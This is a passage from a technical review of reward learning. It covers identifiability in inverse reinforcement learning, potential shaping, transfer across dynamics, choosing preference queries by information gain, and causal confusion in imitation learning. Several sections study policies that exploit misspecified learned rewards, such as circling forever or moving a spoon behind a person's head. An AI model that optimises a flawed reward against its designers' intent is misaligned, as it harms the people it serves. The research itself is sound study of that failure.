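Finishing the task earns only 9 under the learned reward, so the policy that maximizes that reward circles forever and has a true return of 0.

Shaping alone would not have caused this failure. If the same potentials were also applied to the new step, its reward would be $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$, which, after discounting, cancels the 9 from the step before. The learner instead gave the new step a reward of 0 because the training data never constrained it. The failure requires both a misplaced reward and a transition that was unreachable in training.

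A learned reward can lead to the wrong choice when the discount changes, even if no new transitions appear. Suppose a person with a discount of 0.9 can take 4 points now or 10 points after five steps of delay. The delayed reward is worth 5.9 to her, and potential shaping can replace it with an immediate reward of 5.9. A system that later uses a discount of 0.5 should take the 4 points, because the delayed reward is now worth only 0.3. Under the shaped reward, it will still choose the delayed option, because 5.9 is more than 4. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model that permits potential shaping can guarantee the right optimal policies under a different discount, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

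### When the odds change

Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about transferring a reward to an environment with different probabilities. Take any true reward $R_1$, any training dynamics $\tau_1$, any deployment dynamics $\tau_2$, and any function $L(s,a)$ whatsoever. Then there is a reward $R_2$, produced from $R_1$ by S′-redistribution under $\tau_1$, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] = L(s,a)$$

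for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. In training, $R_2$ and the true reward lead to the same behaviour. In deployment, the average reward of the affected actions could be anything.

The proof uses only two linear equations for each state and action. One fixes the average reward under the old probabilities, and the other sets it under the new ones. Both equations can hold at once because the old and new probabilities differ.

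In training, the robot arm's grip held half the time, so the learned rewards of −50 for a firm grip and 60 for a slip had the same average, 5, as the true rewards of 10 and 0. Suppose the engineers fit better rubber pads, and the grip now holds 60% of the time. The true average rises to 6, while the learned average falls to −6. If the arm can stand still for a reward of 0, the better grip will make it stop picking up boxes.

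The theorem applies to everything in the table that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all the demonstrations but not the noisy comparisons. Anyone who compares a clip of a firm grip with a clip of a slip will reveal which she prefers, which gives comparisons an advantage over demonstrations, at least for outcomes that already occur in training.

The result also depends on letting the reward vary with the successor state. If it can depend only on the state and the action, each attempt to grip has a single reward of 5, and there is nothing to redistribute. But the designer has then assumed that the person does not care, at that step, whether the grip held. The designer can often put the outcome into a later state, such as "box in gripper", but the data must include that state, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it may not.

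The theorem shows that transfer is not guaranteed, but it does not predict how often transfer fails. For the pads to have the same effect while raising the success rate to just 51%, the learned reward would need to be −545 for a firm grip and 555 for a slip. A learner that favours small or simple rewards is unlikely to settle on those numbers, but in that case its bias protects the arm and the demonstrations contribute nothing.

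### Feedback from several environments

A natural remedy is to watch the same person in more than one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how well this can work when the learner chooses the tasks. The person has a fixed, unknown reward for each state, between −1 and 1. The learner chooses a task reward to add to it, and the person then acts optimally for the sum.

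In every state, the algorithm lets the demonstrator stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is 0. If she stays, the sum of her own reward and the task reward is at least 0, and if she moves, it is at most 0. The algorithm then adjusts the task reward and collects another demonstration. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for her reward in every state at once, so seven determine it to within 0.01, however many states there are.

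Engineers rarely have that much control. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The learner isn't guaranteed to identify the rewards, since the same task might repeat forever, but it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values. The arm might lift the wrong box the first time it sees a large blue one, and the person's correction would then rule out the reward for redness. The bound doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does, and it holds only if the person notices the mistakes.

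Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person whose choices are partly random. She maximises her reward plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping her actions varied. If a learner knows her policy $\pi$ exactly, then for any function $v$ on states there is exactly one reward that explains the policy and makes $v$ the value of each state:

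$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The policy does not restrict $v$. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ values. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ numbers free.

Suppose the learner also knows her policy in a second environment, with different dynamics or a different discount, and her reward is the same in both. Setting the two formulas equal gives $nk$ equations for the $2n$ unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the state values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that identification fails if some shaping in the first environment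 and some other shaping in the second produce the same reward.

Two environments that differ enough to determine the reward in theory can still be too similar in practice. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies may then produce large errors in the reward. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, which rules out S′-redistribution. For the robot arm, a second room with large blue boxes would help more simply, by making those boxes reachable.

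### When nobody knows how the person plans

All of these results assume a known link between what a person wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can still infer about her preferences without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows her policy $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

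Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one can always define a planner that outputs her actual policy whatever the reward is. If she always lifts the large box, at least four explanations fit:

- She wants large boxes and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of reward.
- Every action she takes is its own reward, worth 1, and she always grabs the largest immediate reward.
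- She wants small boxes and always does the worst she can for her own goal.

Watching her in a second room does not help, because each explanation can be extended to predict whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on how badly a system could do because of this ignorance. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

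Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and they argue that this preference does not help. First, any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, the explanations in which she wants nothing, or in which each action is its own reward, need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Third, a realistic account of a person needs much more, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects her, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

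The third step is a conjecture, supported by examples of how much human judgements of rationality vary, but the argument does not rest entirely on it. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a short piece of code, so the explanation that a person wants small boxes and plans perversely is about as simple as the explanation that she wants large boxes and plans well. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot determine even whether she likes or dislikes what she gets. One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is shortest, but that would assume the answer.

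Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A learner could start from similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because behaviour alone cannot confirm them. One approach they mention starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes. Even the weak assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones would rule out the perverse planner.

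This reply seems right to me, and it limits the theorem's practical force. Inverse reinforcement learning and the Bradley-Terry model already assume some form of noisy rationality, so the theorem's problem does not fully apply to either. Their assumptions are partly false, though, which is a different problem. With such assumptions in place, more environments can help reduce the remaining ambiguity, as long as the model of her planning is accurate enough.

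### A wrong model of the person

How accurate a learner's model of behaviour must be depends on what one wants to learn. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes one model of behaviour while the data comes from another. If the learner assumes Boltzmann-rationality, it needs only that the real person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often to find the optimal policies for the training environment. To get the full ranking of policies right, however, the person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the learner may be wrong only about how reliable she is. A learner that assumes perfect optimality cannot tolerate any such mismatch.

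Errors about how people discount future rewards or how the environment behaves are more serious. Most algorithms assume that people discount by a constant factor per step, but many behavioural studies suggest that discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the weight on a reward falling steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the learned reward is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies in any environment where actions matter. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment behaves. However small that mistake is, the error in the learned reward can then reach at least half of the maximum on their scale, which compares how two rewards rank policies.

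Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner using a continuous model, such as the Boltzmann one, cannot be guaranteed to tolerate even small differences between predicted and actual behaviour. A person who cares very slightly about large boxes and one who cares very slightly about small boxes both behave almost randomly, so a tiny error can make the learner confuse opposite rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. All of these theorems concern the worst case over reward functions, and a typical error may be much milder.

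Learning from comparisons also requires a model of the person. The usual model assumes that she judges each clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

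Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A clip of optimal behaviour has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same logistic curve as before, with regret in place of return. If outcomes are again deterministic, the two models give the same probabilities when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

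Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also collected human preferences in a grid world, where regret predicted the choices better than return did and led to better policies. The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible when the rater does not understand the task.

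*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return, the learner fits the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. In the constructed example above, this gives −4.5 for the step to $s_2$ and 0 for the other three training steps. When each action has only one possible outcome, the optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the system still chooses $s_1$ in the training environment. In deployment, if the learner again gives 0 to the step from $s_1$ back to $s_0$, circling forever and finishing the task both have a learned return of 0, so a policy that never finishes counts as optimal.

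## How much information one demonstration or comparison carries

With unlimited data, the only limit is which reward functions the feedback can distinguish. But a person training a robot arm may answer only a few dozen questions before losing patience, so how much each answer narrows the possibilities also matters.

Information theory measures this in bits. Suppose a learner considers several reward functions $\theta$ and gives each a probability $p(\theta)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy

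$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

Entropy is 0 if the learner is certain, 1 bit if two reward functions are equally likely, and 4 bits if sixteen are. The information gain of a demonstration or comparison is the expected fall in entropy once the learner has seen the person's response $q$:

$$I(\theta; q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\theta\mid q)\big] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q\mid\theta)\big]$$

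The two expressions are always equal, and the second is often easier to compute. It is the learner's uncertainty about how she will respond, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her reward. Some uncertainty would remain because she can make mistakes or have no preference.

### Limits on what one response can carry

A choice between two trajectories has two possible answers, so $H(q)$ cannot exceed 1 bit. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give this as the main weakness of comparisons. The limit does not depend on the length of the clips. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people could also declare a tie, which raises the limit to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The 700 comparisons for one task could therefore carry at most about 1,100 bits, roughly the storage needed for 140 characters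 of plain text. Ranking four answers from a chat model can carry more per judgment, up to $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits.

A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison, up to $T\log_2 k$ bits if the demonstrator chooses among $k$ actions at each of $T$ steps. For a written response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 1,560 bits. Most of this has little to do with the writer's goal, since grammar and topic largely determine the tokens. The information a demonstration gives about the reward also cannot exceed the learner's uncertainty about it.

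Suppose a person wants a box on one of sixteen shelves, and the learner thinks all sixteen are equally likely. If she makes no mistakes, one demonstration shows which shelf she wants, so it carries 4 bits. A comparison between two shelves carries much less. With probability 14/16 she wants neither of them and picks at random, so the gain is $1 - 14/16$, or 0.125 bits. If she can also say that the two are equally good, the gain rises to 0.67 bits, because her answer now shows whether the right shelf is one of the two.

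However, a demonstration can carry a lot of information about things other than what the person wants the robot to do. A clumsy demonstration partly reflects the robot's controls, and people may not want a robot to act as they do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people did not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drove themselves. The paper describes comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations.

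### Size and colour in bits

Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, one that rewards size and one that rewards redness, and thinks them equally likely. Under each function, the better box has a return 2 points higher than the other's, so the person again picks the box she prefers 88% of the time.

If she compares a large red box with a small blue one, she will pick the red one with probability 88% under both reward functions. Whatever she answers, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the two reward functions by the same number, so after rescaling they are still 50% each. The comparison carries 0 bits about whether size or colour matters, and so do 1,000 comparisons like it. A demonstration in the same room also carries 0 bits about this, even if the recording contains hundreds of motor commands.

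Now let her compare a large blue box with a small red one. If she never makes mistakes, one answer settles the matter and carries 1 bit. If she picks the better box with probability 0.88, the gain is

$$1 + 0.88\log_2 0.88 + 0.12\log_2 0.12 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Her answer makes the learner 88% sure of one reward function. Her answer to a second pair of the same kind then gives only 0.21 bits on average, because the learner can mostly predict it. If the two answers agree, the learner is 98% sure.

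The learner here confuses size with redness because the comparisons carry no information about which of the two matters. Even a thousand of them, which could carry up to 1,000 bits, would not settle it. Hwang and colleagues blame causal confusion partly on how little information each comparison carries, but in this example the one-bit limit only slows learning. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which a comparison shows that one mushroom is better than another but not why. To find out why, the learner needs either a different kind of answer or a different pair.

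### Choosing the next comparison

In active learning, the learner picks the pairs itself. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a method for this called volume removal. The reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $\omega$, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. Each answer multiplies the probability of every $\omega$ by how well that $\omega$ predicted the answer. The total is then below 1, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removed. The learner looks for the pair $Q$ with the largest expected removal:

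$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[1 - P(q\mid Q,\omega)\big]$$

In a driving simulator, a method that chose its questions and constructed new trajectories for them found the desired reward faster than methods that skipped either step.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the formula, which gives its highest possible score to two identical trajectories. Every reward function gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer removes half of the volume but leaves the relative probabilities of the reward functions unchanged. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for a good pair usually gets stuck before it finds an identical pair. They propose choosing the pair with the largest information gain instead. The table gives both scores for the learner that is unsure about size and colour, when the person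 is right 88% of the time.

| Pair | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Large red box, small blue box | 0.21 | 0 |
| Large blue box, small red box | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Two identical boxes | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal also tends to produce pairs that are almost identical. If a robot's best speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, the method may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same to the person choosing. Information gain avoids such pairs because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. It favours pairs where she can choose easily but the learner cannot predict her choice.

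Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each, and the information-gain method learned faster on all four. The simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, but real people may not. In the user studies, 15 people answered questions on two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions on a physical robot arm. Half of the questions came from each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Participants first ranked the features in plain language to keep their answers consistent, so people without that preparation might answer more erratically.

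These methods choose one question at a time without planning ahead, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues wrote a year later that information gain has no such guarantee. The difficulty is that an answer can make a later question more valuable.

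Information gain provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets the minimum gain that justifies a question, given demands such as the person's time, and the learner stops when no question is expected to provide more than that. If the minimum for a question about the boxes is 0.3 bits, the learner asks the first question, which is worth 0.47 bits, but not the second, which is worth 0.21. It then has a 12% chance of being wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm from lifting the wrong box, which the designer would have to take into account when setting the minimum.

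### Starting from a demonstration

DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced, combines the two kinds of feedback. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, which the learner uses to form a rough idea of her reward. It then asks her to compare trajectories. With $\Phi(\xi)$ for the total features of a demonstration $\xi$, the starting belief about the weights is

$$b_0(\omega) \propto p(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,\omega\cdot\sum_{\xi}\Phi(\xi)\Big)$$

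where $p(\omega)$ is the belief before any feedback and $\beta_D$ expresses how reliable the demonstrations are. Each answer $q$ to a query $Q$ then multiplies the belief by $P(q\mid Q,\omega)$, and the learner chooses the next query using the updated belief. Palan and colleagues chose queries by volume removal, while the 2020 version can also use information gain and the stopping rule.

The formula for the starting belief leaves out how well the alternatives would have scored. If both boxes on the table were red and the person lifted the larger one, the formula would assign more probability to reward functions that favour red, even though she could not have picked another colour. Bıyık and colleagues normally set $\beta_D$ to 0.02, which limits how far one demonstration can shift the belief.

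In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after one demonstration and 10 comparisons. Without the demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons to match that result on a driving task, 35 on a spacecraft landing task, and 20 on a task of reaching with a robot arm. On the robot arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of demonstrations on that task, which made the learner more confident about the wrong weights.

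They also argue that the demonstrations should come first. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, because the learner does not choose it, but the learner can choose better questions once demonstrations have given it a rough idea of the reward.

In one study, 15 people each trained a physical robot arm twice, once using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The arm had to reach a goal, stay low and avoid an obstacle. Participants rated the DemPref robot as better at the task. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned too large a weight for avoiding the obstacle, which caused no problem in the training scene but kept the arm away from the goal when the obstacle was closer. Participants did not find DemPref easier to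 use, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each question.

### Doing a task and teaching it

So far the demonstrator has simply done the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied how people behave when they want someone to learn from watching. Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task, and who uses Bayes' rule to infer her reward $R$ from a trajectory $j$. A teacher anticipates this inference and picks trajectories that lead the observer to the right reward:

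$$P_{\text{showing}}(j\mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that the demonstrator picks the most helpful trajectory more consistently. For example, 2, 18 and 202 are more helpful for teaching what "even" means than 2, 2 and 2, although all of these numbers are even.

In one experiment, 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. Half the participants just did the task, and the other half knew that a second person would watch their moves and apply the lessons to a new grid. The people who were teaching crossed more kinds of safe tile and revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). Both groups earned about the same number of points, so you could not tell from the points alone who was teaching. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes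 that nobody is teaching it, still learned the rewards more accurately from the teachers, but a cloned policy would copy their detours.

A learner can infer more from a demonstration if it knows the person is teaching. Suppose a table holds a large red box, a large blue box and a small red box. The person wants a box that is large, red or both, and the learner thinks these three goals are equally likely, so it starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A person who is just doing the task picks one of the two large boxes at random if they care only about size, one of the two red boxes at random if they care only about redness, and the large red box if they care about both.

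If she lifts the large red box, a learner that assumes she is just doing the task gives a 50% probability to her wanting both size and redness, and 25% each to her wanting only size or only redness. A good teacher who wanted only size would have lifted the large blue box, since that rules out the other two goals, and one who wanted only redness would have lifted the small red box. So a learner that knows she is a good teacher can conclude that she wants both. On average, the learner's uncertainty falls by the full 1.58 bits if she teaches and the learner knows it, by 1.08 bits if she teaches but the learner assumes she is just doing the task, and by 0.58 bits if she is just doing the task and the learner assumes so.

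*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) compares this reasoning to how people understand language. If a friend says she ate some of the pizza, you infer that some is left, because she would have said so if she had eaten it all.

The inference fails if the learner wrongly assumes that the person is teaching it. Suppose she wants only size and lifts the large red box because it is closer. The learner concludes with certainty that she also cares about redness. Across the three possible goals, it is wrong a third of the time but always certain. A learner that assumes she is just doing the task would be wrong equally often if it had to guess, but after seeing her lift the large red box, it would give its guess only a 50% chance of being right. It could then ask her to compare the large blue box with the large red one. The learner that wrongly assumes a teacher has no uncertainty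 left, so it would value every further question at 0 bits and stop asking.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a learner can also be unsure whether someone is teaching. If the learner thinks the person is equally likely to be teaching or just doing the task, it assigns a 67% probability to "both" after seeing her lift the large red box, so it still has reason to ask another question.

### A feature the learner does not have

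All these calculations cover only the reward functions that the learner considers. Bıyık and colleagues and Palan and colleagues both assume that the features are given and only the weights are unknown. If the person cares about something the features don't capture, the learner can gain many bits by its own count and still be wrong about what the person wants.

Suppose she wants a box that is not torn, but the learner has features only for size and colour. It shows her ten pairs, each with a large blue box and a small red one. In every pair, one box, chosen at random, is torn. She always picks the undamaged box, so she is equally likely to choose the large or the small one. If she chooses the large one six times out of ten, the learner assigns a 98% probability to her caring about size and, by its own calculation, has gained 0.87 bits. An exact tie has a probability of only 25%, so in three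 cases out of four the learner ends up at least 98% sure of a wrong answer, either size or colour.

An engineer could notice a problem, because a person who cared about size and was right 88% of the time would choose the large box six times or fewer in only about 2% of such tests. But that does not show which feature is missing. A learner that also estimates the person's reliability could make the feature confusion error that Bobu and Peng describe and attribute the result to carelessness.

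Better query selection does not help with this problem. The most useful pair would be two large blue boxes, one torn and one whole. The learner cannot distinguish them, so their information gain is 0, the lowest possible value. Volume removal would give them the highest possible score, but only because of its flaw. Even if she saw this pair twenty times and chose the whole box every time, the learner's belief would not change, because a reward for size and a reward for redness both predict each answer with probability 50%.

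A more flexible reward function would not solve it either. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships. This helps if the person prefers medium-sized boxes to both small and large ones. But however flexible a model is, it can use only its inputs, and damage is not one of them.

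A teacher may also fail to convey the feature, because she chooses examples based on what she thinks the learner can perceive. *Show or Tell* (2020) tested this with a game in which teachers and learners perceived different things. The mismatch hurt teaching through language more than teaching through demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

A system can get around this limit by using the person's answers to learn the features themselves. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) start with a vision network already trained on large image collections. A person ranks videos of a robot by preference, and the network learns to place two videos close together if she likes them about equally. The system then rewards the robot for behaviour whose visual features match those of videos she prefers. In one task, the robot had to pick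 up a bag of chips by its edges to avoid crushing them. Collecting 200 rankings for a task took about a day, and Tian and colleagues report that their method needed a fifth as much human preference data. It built its reward from 20 human rankings, then used that reward to generate more rankings automatically.

Such a network can probably represent a torn box, unlike a list of two features. However, the person's rankings carry information about damage only if the videos include both torn and whole boxes. The rankings can separate damage from something else in the picture, such as the lighting, only if the two vary independently.

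## Experiments in which accurate learners rely on the wrong features

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a driving example to explain how extra information can make a cloned policy worse. In the example, a car learns to drive by behavioural cloning from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the car does not stop for pedestrians. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

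The same thing can happen without a light, because a driver usually does the same thing from one moment to the next. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes on ten separate occasions. A policy that repeats her previous action is wrong only in the ten frames where she starts braking and the ten where she stops, so it is 98% accurate. But when the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, so if the car sets off without braking, it never brakes.

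### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One could also see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out data almost without error. When the policies performed the tasks themselves, those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action scored lower despite having a lower held-out loss.

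They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But when driving, it went about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without the path. The uncertainty on both collision figures is large, but two other groups had also reported that driving policies did worse when given history.

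### Finding out which inputs matter

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing different sets of inputs. They train one network while hiding different random selections of its inputs and telling it which ones are hidden, so that it learns a policy for every possible selection. They then run some of these policies and record how well each performs, or ask the expert what she would do in the states where the policies disagree most. With 30 inputs there are about a billion selections, so they assume that each input affects performance independently and estimate those effects by linear regression.

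On the valley car and the hopping robot, this method found the right inputs and recovered most of the lost performance after tens of trial runs. Asking the expert also helped on both tasks. It took far fewer queries than the standard method, which asks her about the states that the policy reaches and needed tens of thousands of queries for the hopping robot. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games.

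The method has to be able to hide one feature without hiding another. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the valley car's three inputs by a random rotation, its score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Somebody also has to score the trial runs, and cloning was supposed to make scoring unnecessary. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tests the method only on tasks where the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. The 2020 paper deals only with copying the previous action, and its own method needs no trial runs during training.

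*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) finds misleading inputs by changing how demonstrations start, which engineers can often control. In the room with two boxes, they could change which boxes are on the table before the person begins. The method then hides the misleading inputs, and it needs no expert queries or reward. On two simple simulated tasks, it performed nearly as well as a policy whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

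### An objection from the study of drift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures in de Haan and colleagues' experiments came from limited data or an unsuitable network rather than from causality, and were made worse by the feedback loop in which a policy's mistakes become its next inputs. The policy in those experiments could see everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, cloning would find that policy. When Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with stronger optimisation and different kinds of network, they got reasonable results.

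The two explanations imply different remedies. In the recording with ten stops, 20 frames contradict the rule of repeating the previous action, and a network that fitted every frame would have to use the view of the road. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find the demonstrated states that the policy visits more often than the expert did, and giving those states more weight. This works only if the expert at least occasionally visited every state the policy reaches. It would not help in the room where every large box is red, because no frame recorded there contradicts the rule of reaching for red.

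An experiment on a physical robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) seems to belong to the first kind. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background was associated with the horizontal pull. A diffusion policy, a current type of network for robot control, succeeded in only 44% of attempts, because it often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when this made the upper book fall. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. A rival method for filtering demonstrations attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but did not cause the error.

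### Three tasks with accurate reward models

In 2022, Tien and colleagues released the first systematic study of the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons (published in 2023). They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

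Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on each task's true reward function. They made the expert choose random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced trajectories of very different quality. They then labelled every pair of trajectories according to the true reward, without human feedback. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, or 52,326 pairs. A small network learned a reward from the labelled pairs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

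| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The network had less to learn from than the number of comparisons suggests. The labels contained no errors, so all 52,326 follow from a single ranking of the 324 trajectories, which contains at most about 2,240 bits of information.

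### Ruling out the optimiser

To check whether the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to optimise the learned reward, Tien and colleagues used that reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward had the higher learned return in Reacher (45.0 versus 3.4), Feeding (277 versus 124) and Itch Scratching (16.6 versus 10.3). The algorithm had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, and the policy was bad because the learned reward was wrong.

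The check can also show that the training algorithm is at fault, not the reward. In a fourth task, a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, the policy trained on the learned reward from the largest dataset also did badly. The learned reward gave that policy a return of only 191, compared with 816 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the reward ranked the two policies correctly and the algorithm had failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues attribute the better learned reward to the simplicity of the task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

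### How the spoon went past the mouth

Let $d$ be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, which becomes negative when the spoon is behind it. The part of the true reward that concerns distance is highest at the mouth and falls in both directions. The learned reward kept rising as $d$ fell:

$$r_{\text{true}} = -|d| \qquad\qquad r_{\text{learned}} \approx -d$$

The true and learned rewards are identical in front of the mouth. Both give −10 to a spoon 10 cm away and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. Few if any of the training trajectories went behind the person's head, so the comparisons, including those kept for testing, hardly ever distinguished the two rewards. But a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth has a true score of −20 and a learned score of +20, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A saliency map of the learned reward supports this explanation. The score's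 sensitivity to the spoon's signed distance from the mouth stayed almost constant throughout the trajectory, whereas under a correct reward it would change sign at the mouth.

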